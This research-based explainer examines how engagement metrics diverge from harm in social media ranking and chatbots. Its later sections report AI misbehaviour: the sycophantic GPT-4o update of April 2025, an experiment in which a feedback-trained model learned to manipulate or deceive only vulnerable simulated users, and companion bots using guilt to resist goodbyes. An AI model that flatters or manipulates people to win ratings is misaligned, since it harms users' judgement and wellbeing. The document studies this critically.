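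Estimates based on rare user reactions are even harder to correct. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and users press thumbs-down on 2% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall thumbs-down rate is 0.515%. If the share of harmful replies doubled, the rate would rise only to 0.53%, a change that could also occur if users were slightly more irritable that week. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is only 0.015 here, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in the thumbs-down rate changes the estimated prevalence of harm by about 0.7 percentage points.

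### Combining a few labels with many signals

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids relying on an old audit. It estimates prevalence from a new random sample of labels and uses the signal, which is available for every view, to correct for chance in the sample:

estimate = harmful share of the sample + λ × (flagged share of all views − flagged share of the sample)

Suppose raters label 2,000 random views and find 50 harmful ones, or 2.5%. The platform flags 3% of all views but only 2.6% of this sample, so the sample probably contains slightly too little harm. With λ = 0.335, the estimate is 2.5% + 0.335 × (3% − 2.6%), or about 2.63%.

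λ sets how much the estimate relies on the signal. For a yes-or-no flag, its best value is the harmful share of flagged views minus the harmful share of unflagged ones, here about 35% − 1.6%, or 0.33. Setting λ to 1 would treat each extra flag as an extra harmful view and, with a flag this poor, would make the estimate noisier than using the labels alone. If the signal is useless, the best λ is zero and the estimate is the sample average.

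For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the signal is bad, because the two flagged shares are equal on average in a random sample. Choosing λ from the same labels adds only a small bias in a large sample. A sudden fall in the signal's sensitivity therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This is no longer guaranteed if the labels come from posts that users reported, because those posts aren't a random sample.

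The gain depends on the correlation, ρ, between the signal and the labels. With the best λ and far more unlabelled views than labelled ones, the variance falls by a fraction ρ²:

equivalent number of labels = labels / (1 − ρ²)

The flag in the example has a correlation of 0.36 with harm, so it makes 2,000 labels as informative as about 2,290 labels without it. A correlation of 0.8, which a good harm classifier might reach, would make them as informative as about 5,560. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models for predicting survey answers typically reached a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. A signal with that correlation with harm would make 2,000 labels as informative as 2,083.

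Engagement signals therefore save very little labelling unless they follow harm closely, and the platform needs labels to find out whether they do.

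## Where engagement and harm diverge in social media feeds

Platforms rarely publish harm labels alongside their engagement data, so most public evidence on how the two relate comes from outside researchers. Volunteers typically install a browser extension that records their feed, hides some posts or changes the order. The researchers then ask the volunteers or a language model to judge the posts.

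### Twitter's ranking and what its users wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023 with 806 American users (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). For each user, they collected the ten tweets at the top of the algorithm's feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

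The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations (SD).

| Users' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| The author is angry (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| The author is angry (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| The author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| The tweet improves my view of the other side | −0.17 |
| I want to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
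| I want to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Anger appeared in 62% of the political tweets the algorithm chose and 52% of those in the newest-first feed. Hostility to the other side appeared in 46% and 38%, respectively.

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political tweets. Twitter had already found in A/B tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Time spent and average satisfaction would therefore both have supported launching it, and the company would have noticed the problem with political tweets only by scoring them separately.

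The researchers also simulated a feed ranked by what users said they wanted, choosing ten of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. This feed was less angry and less hostile than the algorithm's. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Replacing clicks with a survey would thus keep the hostility that people enjoy. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced attacks on both sides.

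The audit covered only the top of each feed at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Readers' politics may also have influenced their answers, although labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results.

### Replies and clashing values on X

One reason a ranker may select posts that people don't want is that people argue with them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. The users completed a standard survey of 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. An AI model then scored the values expressed in two feeds for each user, one with every post from accounts they followed and the other selected by X's algorithm.

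People mostly followed accounts that matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that clashed with those values. It favoured posts about tradition, rules and keeping society safe over posts about caring for others, being dependable or protecting nature. According to the researchers' account in Stuff, the mismatch between promoted posts and users' values was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

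The researchers also recorded what users did over 24 hours. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports that users generally liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and those Democrats replied to slightly conflicted with their values on average. Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, reports that only 6.8% of interactions were replies.

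Even so few replies can dominate a ranking. In X's 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. If the other 93.2% of interactions were all likes, and predictions matched behaviour on average, then

replies' share of the positive score = (6.8 × 13.5) / (6.8 × 13.5 + 93.2 × 0.5) ≈ 66%

The share would be about 42% with the reply weight of 5 that X published in August 2026. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody outside X knows which weights were in use when the researchers collected their data.

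Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes further, stating that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The likes and reposts don't support that as a general rule. The study was also observational, so it can't show that replies caused the mismatch. Petrova mentions that posts popular across X tended to fit Republican values, which could put posts that clash with Democrats' values in their feeds even if no Democrat replied to them.

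X had not formally responded to the study by 19 August 2026, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026). Nikita Bier said ragebait fell by a factor of ten after X changed its ranking. Repeating the 2024 measurements would test only part of that claim, because a clash of values isn't the same as ragebait. For example, a post about border security may clash with a reader's priorities without provoking or harming them.

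### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

Audits show which posts a ranker favours, but testing whether toxic posts themselves increase engagement requires removing them. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*) reports an experiment that did this with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks of recording, a browser extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks.

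A post counted as toxic if a model predicted that at least three in ten human raters would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid 7% of posts and comments, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

| Outcome, per user | Change |
|---|---|
| Combined engagement index | −0.054 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes a day (−9.2%) |
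| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 a day (−27%) |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.5 a day (−6%) |
| Time on 38 other sites | +1.8 minutes a day (+22%) |
| Toxicity of the user's own Facebook posts and comments | −30% |
| Toxicity of the user's own Twitter posts and comments | −25% |

An A/B test of the same change on Facebook would have shown less time spent and less advertising, so a team judging by those metrics would probably have rejected the change. The test would not have measured the extra time people spent elsewhere, mainly on other social media such as Reddit. The fall in engagement could be good or bad for users, since the lost time might otherwise have gone into quarrels they regretted.

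A further experiment investigated this by showing posts to another 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing. Participants also said how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. There was only suggestive evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one, and profanity made no clear difference. They found hateful posts less entertaining than similar neutral ones, and profane posts more entertaining. A toxicity score that treats hatred and swearing alike therefore combines posts that affect readers differently.

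The participants in the field experiment were heavy desktop users, most of whom were recruited through Twitter advertisements. The effect on the combined index was small, and the model could evaluate only text.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Platforms more often lower a post's rank than hide it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested lowering posts' rank on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

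In one experiment, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for a week. In the other, it inserted extra flagged posts at random positions. Control groups saw their usual feeds. The researchers asked everyone to rate their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in flagged posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
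| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 points | −2.48 points |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

The researchers estimate that Americans' feelings changed by about two or three points on this scale over three years. However, the 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. The differences in anger and sadness had disappeared when participants were surveyed the day after the experiment.

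The early version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In the version that *Science* published in 2025, according to ScienceBlog, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but reacted to the posts they saw at slightly higher rates. A platform could describe this result as a gain or a loss, depending on whether it measured rates or totals. If someone who liked 5% of 100 posts now likes 5.3% of 90, their like rate has risen, but their likes have fallen from 5 to about 4.8.

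Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranker could therefore promote hostility because it promotes politics. In that case, reducing all political content would reduce hostility, but also useful political discussion.

William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds for Bluesky, a smaller network that allows this, so that they would know how the algorithm worked. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest first, and the third reduced the reach of toxic posts and very frequent posters.

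Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with the third feed than with the engagement feed. But Bluesky's users lean left, and two months may be too short for some effects to appear.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) also reports that changing what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit reduced polarisation without lowering engagement. Of the 17,095 people who installed its extension, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, so the result applies more to people willing to keep such a tool than to users in general.

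### Company evidence from Facebook and Instagram

Facebook had found similar problems years earlier. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg warned that people would probably spend less time on the site. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, the ranking system gave a like one point, a reaction icon or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. The company wanted to encourage conversation, but an argument could earn as many points as a conversation between friends.

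The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the angry reaction's weight in feed ranking in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before. Unlike the toxic-content experiment, this change apparently involved no trade-off with engagement.

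Zuckerberg described a more general pattern in a November 2018 note. He wrote that wherever Facebook drew the line for what it allowed, posts close to the line got more engagement on average, even when people said afterwards that they didn't like them. The note illustrated this with a schematic curve instead of data. Piccardi and colleagues' result for hostile political posts suggests that the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of content.

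Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who disclosed internal documents, argued in 2021 that optimising for likes, comments and reshares would keep promoting hateful content. Mark Zuckerberg replied that it would be illogical for Facebook to push angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues give some anecdotal evidence on how strong the pressure from advertisers is. After Elon Musk took over Twitter in 2022, many advertisers complained about the content near their ads. The average price of 1,000 ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, but recovered to $2.23 in 2024.

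Instagram also surveyed users about bad experiences in 2021, and 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, gave the figures to the US Senate in 2023. The share of users who said they had witnessed bullying in the past week was also about 100 times what the company's prevalence figures seemed to imply. Meta replied that prevalence figures and surveys measure different things, and that it acts on both.

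Meta is right about the difference. Suppose 0.05% of views are of bullying, and a user sees 500 posts a week. If the bullying posts are spread at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

One user in five can therefore see bullying every week even when its prevalence per view is low. The two figures can also differ because users count things that the company's rules allow. Unwanted advances in private messages wouldn't appear in a sample of feed views.

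### Evidence that points the other way

Replacing an engagement-based feed can also make some problems worse. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give randomly chosen, consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not change measurably.

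The increase in untrustworthy content probably reflects parts of Facebook's ranking system other than engagement prediction. Facebook also demotes posts that it predicts are false or problematic. A newest-first feed removes both the demotions and the engagement predictions, so the comparison can't show what engagement signals do alone. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues added that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, which may have made its usual algorithm look better than it normally would.

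*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a much larger test, in which an Indian platform switched off personalisation for some of the 8 million users in the experiment. They shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind. The number of toxic posts a person shares can be written as

toxic shares = posts viewed × shares per view × toxic fraction of shares

A user who views 20% fewer posts will share 20% fewer toxic ones even if the other two factors stay the same. A fall in toxic shares can therefore mean that the feed has become less interesting while the user is just as willing to spread hate.

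Removing toxic posts may worsen the mental health of the people who would have seen them. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 desktop users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points.

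Hiding the same proportion of other content at random had no such effect, so seeing less content doesn't by itself explain the harm. People also became lonelier. The harm was greater for those whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit. Most of the hidden political posts whose side the researchers could identify came from the user's own side. The researchers suggest that people lost touch with what those around them were discussing, and no longer saw some of the bad behaviour that had made them feel better about their own.

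The study has a strong design and a surprising result, but it is only one study, and its participants chose to install an extension. It measures effects on readers, and the researchers stress that toxic content can still harm the people it attacks. Hiding abuse could protect those people while making some readers lonelier.

### Disliked, hostile, false and harmful posts

Some of the disagreement between these studies arises because they measured different things.

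| Study | What it measured | Who or what judged | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Disliked posts | The user | Engagement ranking chose less-wanted political posts |
| Epstein and colleagues | Clashes with the user's values | A survey and an AI model | X's ranking promoted them |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts | A model trained on human ratings | Hiding them reduced engagement |
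| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile partisan posts | A language model | No more engagement than other political posts |
| Guess and colleagues | Posts from untrustworthy sources | Ratings of sources | Less common in Facebook's ranked feed than in a newest-first one |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues | Anxiety and depression | Symptom questionnaires | Worse after hiding toxic posts |

A post can belong to any combination of these groups. A tenant's angry, accurate account of a dangerous landlord is hostile but may protect other tenants. A friendly video recommending a useless cancer treatment is false and harmful, though viewers may like it and a toxicity filter is unlikely to flag it. Many disliked posts, such as a former partner's holiday photos, harm nobody.

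A ranker can therefore reduce one problem while increasing another. In the 2020 experiment, the newest-first feed contained less incivility than the feed ranked by Facebook's algorithm but more content from unreliable sources, so whether it looked safer would depend on which of the two was measured. None of the feed experiments labelled posts using a full written definition of harm, which a platform's reviewers need. The experiments show that engagement can favour disliked and hostile posts, which is a good reason to check for harm, but they don't measure how much harm a feed contains.

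### How ranking changes what people post

All these comparisons take existing posts as given. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that ranking also changes which posts people write. Creators notice what spreads and make more of it, and people who never see a ranked feed still read those posts. Ranking could therefore do lasting damage to public information even if a few months of exposure barely changed anyone's beliefs.

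This would make audits like the one by Milli and colleagues underestimate the effect of ranking, as they point out. Suppose 20% of posts are hostile and the ranker gives each one 1.5 times the reach of other posts. Hostile posts then get about 27% of views. If creators respond by making 30% of their posts hostile, that share rises to about 39%. An audit would compare the 39% with the 30% in a newest-first feed and find an effect of 9 points, but the full effect, measured from the original 20%, is 19 points.

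Experiments on readers are also poorly suited to detecting this response. If a platform hides hostile posts from 1% of its users, someone who writes such posts loses about 1% of their audience and has little reason to change. These experiments can show only whether people post differently after *seeing* different content, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the toxic-content experiment, the toxicity of users' own posts fell by a quarter or more. But the engagement feed on Bluesky didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared, and *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports no change in behaviour in two trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor.

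To measure how creators respond, a platform could randomly change the reach of different creators' hostile posts for several months and compare what they write. It could also change the ranking for whole communities, so that most of a creator's audience is affected.

The public evidence from Facebook is weaker but fits Clementson's argument. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Facebook's researchers reported in 2019 that political parties in Europe had complained about the 2018 change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. The estimate has no comparison group, and the party has an interest in blaming Facebook for its own negativity.

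Zuckerberg's 2018 note also proposed giving posts less reach the closer they came to breaking the rules, so that creators would have less reason to make borderline posts. Facebook has to recognise these posts before they spread, using classifiers trained and checked with harm labels.

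## Where engagement and harm diverge in chat systems

Training a chat model on users' approval can change what it tells them, and the user who approves of a response is often the one it could harm. A user who is told that their hopeless business plan is brilliant, or that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault, may well press thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By OpenAI's own account, the new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

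OpenAI's engineers had tried to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.30 above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 0.12 towards flattery. The honest reply still scores 0.18 higher after any one change but 0.06 lower after all three, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

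OpenAI still says that thumbs ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But these ratings can miss sycophancy, since users may not complain about a flattering reply. OpenAI also says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

Before the launch, the model did well on the standard test sets, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

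By Sunday the company had enough evidence to change the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy, to take testers' impressions more seriously and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### How return visits figured in the decision

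*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT to a handful using intelligence and safety scores, then tested those with users. Four employees said that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

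The reporters describe a more explicit warning than OpenAI does. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. According to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy because HH went too far in validating users and keeping them talking.

The employees who examined HH blamed its training for giving too much weight to exchanges users liked, while OpenAI publicly blamed several changes. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

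The rollback restored a version from late March, which chief executive Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of what happened that spring and summer. Case reports also can't show how many of these people, out of 800 million weekly users, would have fallen ill anyway.

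User preferences had influenced GPT-4o long before April. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) write that relying on user feedback helped make the model sycophantic and significantly raised engagement. According to the longer text of their report, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users two replies side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained on their choices.

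Early versions of the model trained heavily on these choices were hardly better at science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. One person who worked on the model called the rise in daily users a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

Side-by-side choices avoid one weakness of thumbs ratings because users compare each reply with an alternative, but these choices still record only which reply the user prefers at that moment.

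Average engagement can also hide serious harm to a small group. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a new version, given to 100,000 people in an A/B test, doubles that share to 0.14%, so that 70 more people show these signs. Even if all 70 stopped using ChatGPT, the share of users who return would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, and a one-point gain among everyone else would hide the drop. Many of the people in the press reports used ChatGPT for hours every day, so they would have raised the return rate.

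A safer model can also score worse on return visits. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which agreed with users less readily. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the charity Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Many users found it cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

That month, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but did watch whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals", although OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to stop those signals becoming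 too powerful.

When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested again. According to Fortune (2026), the model's remaining daily users made up 0.1% of ChatGPT's total. Their loyalty shows how much they valued the model, but not whether it was good for them.

### What people rated highly in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, comes closest to comparing ratings with harm labels on a deployed system. It looks for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm that someone's neighbours are spying on them, call a partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

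The researchers used the first of their two samples, 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, to measure prevalence. A language model rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations were rated severe for distortion of beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

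More than 95% of the automated ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a mild conversation rated as moderate as agreement. For beliefs, the model rated about 1 conversation in 60 as mild and 1 in 245 as moderate. If it had rated one in ten mild conversations as moderate, over 40% of its moderate ratings would be wrong.

The second sample contained more than 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall.

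The researchers then looked for signs in the text that the distortion had actually happened. Ratings fell below the baseline when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that seemed at odds with their own values, but stayed above it when users had adopted false beliefs.

The ratings are low partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone who writes that is already dissatisfied. People who sent a damaging message and never came back, or never blamed Claude, don't appear in the group.

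A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy usually has no such regret. In the first sample, the researchers found signs of an adopted false belief in 0.048% of conversations and of a distorted action in 0.018%. Ignoring any overlap, nearly three quarters of the detected cases were of the kind that users rate well. A company that treated a thumbs-up as a sign of safety would count most of these cases as safe.

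The ratings are also limited because people choose whether to give them, and they tend to do so when a conversation was unusually good or bad. As with Meta's hearts, the subject may matter too. If satisfied users are more likely to rate a personal conversation than one about work, personal conversations will get better ratings even if they satisfy no more people. Sharma and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subjects, which makes this explanation less likely, but people discussing the same subject could still differ in how likely they are to rate.

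Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the recipe in the third reply and ignored the bad advice in the tenth. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The study shows that approval was correlated with potential harm in Claude's feedback data, but it doesn't show that the distorting replies caused the approval.

Potentially distorting conversations also became more common in the rated sample over the year. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Claude may also have made fewer basic mistakes, so that fewer people rated it for those and personal conversations made up more of the sample. A company that tracked harm only through rated conversations couldn't tell which explanation was right.

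### A preference model that made little difference

High ratings matter most if training on them changes how a model behaves. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a standard reward model, or *preference model*, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit distorting answers, used Claude to generate up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best.

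Suppose 40% of the drafts for every prompt are distorting. A preference model whose scores are unrelated to distortion will choose a distorting reply about 40% of the time, regardless of the number of drafts. A model that always ranks distorting drafts below the others will choose one only when every draft is distorting, which happens for about one in 10,000 prompts with ten drafts. The standard model behaved much like the first, as giving it more drafts did not change the share of distorting replies much.

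So this preference model did not favor these replies the way users' ratings did, perhaps because its training also covered honesty and harmlessness, but it provided little protection against them. The result comes from artificial prompts and a noisy automated grader, which sometimes graded identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase like "but you know best".

### Experiments with flattering advice

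Researchers must control who receives flattery to find out whether flattery itself earns approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In two of the studies, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's behaviour. The forum had decided that the person was in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the person's actions. In the third study, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

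The table shows how users of the approving chatbot differed from users of the disapproving one in the live conversations. All answers were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Difference in points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |

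The effects on people's judgement were larger with the imagined dilemmas. Participants' belief that they were right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and their willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

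People were randomly assigned to see different replies, so the replies must have caused these differences. Approving replies scored higher on quality ratings and intention to return, even though they made people less willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain this reluctance.

Ratings were also a poor guide to influence. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but its approval changed their judgement as much as the supposed person's did.

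The experiments had no neutral condition, so the gap of 1.03 points could mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as agreement.

The result of the live experiment is also harder to call harmful, because the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts in which nobody had established who was at fault. A participant who had been right may have been better off not apologising. The forum's verdicts strengthen the case for harm in the imagined dilemmas, but those participants had no relationship to lose. All three experiments measured intentions a few minutes after the advice, and none checked whether people later reconciled or returned to the chatbot.

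The same team compared 11 chat models' judgments with the forum's verdicts. On 2,000 posts where the forum had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The human rate is zero only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict, but 51% is still high for writers whom other people judged to be in the wrong.

### What a model learns from simulated users

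Cheng and colleagues collected ratings from their participants but didn't train a model on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chat model to please simulated users, which were language models playing people seeking emotional support or practical help. The chat model reliably learned to manipulate or deceive these users when that earned better ratings.

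In one version, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. A random check of 20 users would include no vulnerable users two times in three, and a company would need to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Filtering out bad replies during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

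The simulation shows that training on feedback can produce this behaviour, since the researchers controlled the reward. How often it happens in practice depends on how closely real users resemble the simulated ones and on what other rewards the company uses. Meta's experiment with Love reactions, which kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, led to needless goodbyes and slightly more rule-breaking, but nothing so extreme.

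### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Some companion apps try to stop people from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 1,200 times to chatbots on six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. In 37% of cases the chatbot answered with an emotional appeal. Some appeals used guilt ("You're leaving already?") and others used curiosity, such as an offer to show the user a selfie.

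GPT-4o played the users in this audit and said goodbye after four exchanges, so the 37% measures how the apps respond to a farewell, not what a typical customer experiences. Many people close the app without saying goodbye. In two collections of real conversations with AI companions, around 12% contained a farewell. If users of the audited apps said goodbye at the same rate, they would meet one of these appeals in about 4% of conversations. People who exchanged many messages were much more likely to say goodbye, so they would meet the appeals more often.

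In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is probably so large because people who get a polite goodbye have little reason to write again. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. An annoyed reply such as "I told you, I have to go" adds as much to a message count as an interested one.

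A model trained to predict continued conversation could learn such farewells without anyone scripting them. Chai's 2023 label for continued conversation would have counted a guilt trip as a success if it provoked two angry replies. The audit can't show whether any of the apps' behavior arose this way.

In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people feel manipulated, more inclined to quit the app and more likely to criticise it to others. These effects were strongest when the language was needy or coercive. A company would get some warning from a longer-term measure of engagement, because users who stay longer in one session may later quit. It would get no such warning about flattering advice, because people said they were more likely to come back.

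### Heavy use and loneliness

Researchers need longer studies to detect harm that builds up over weeks. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and that using voice instead of text made no difference.

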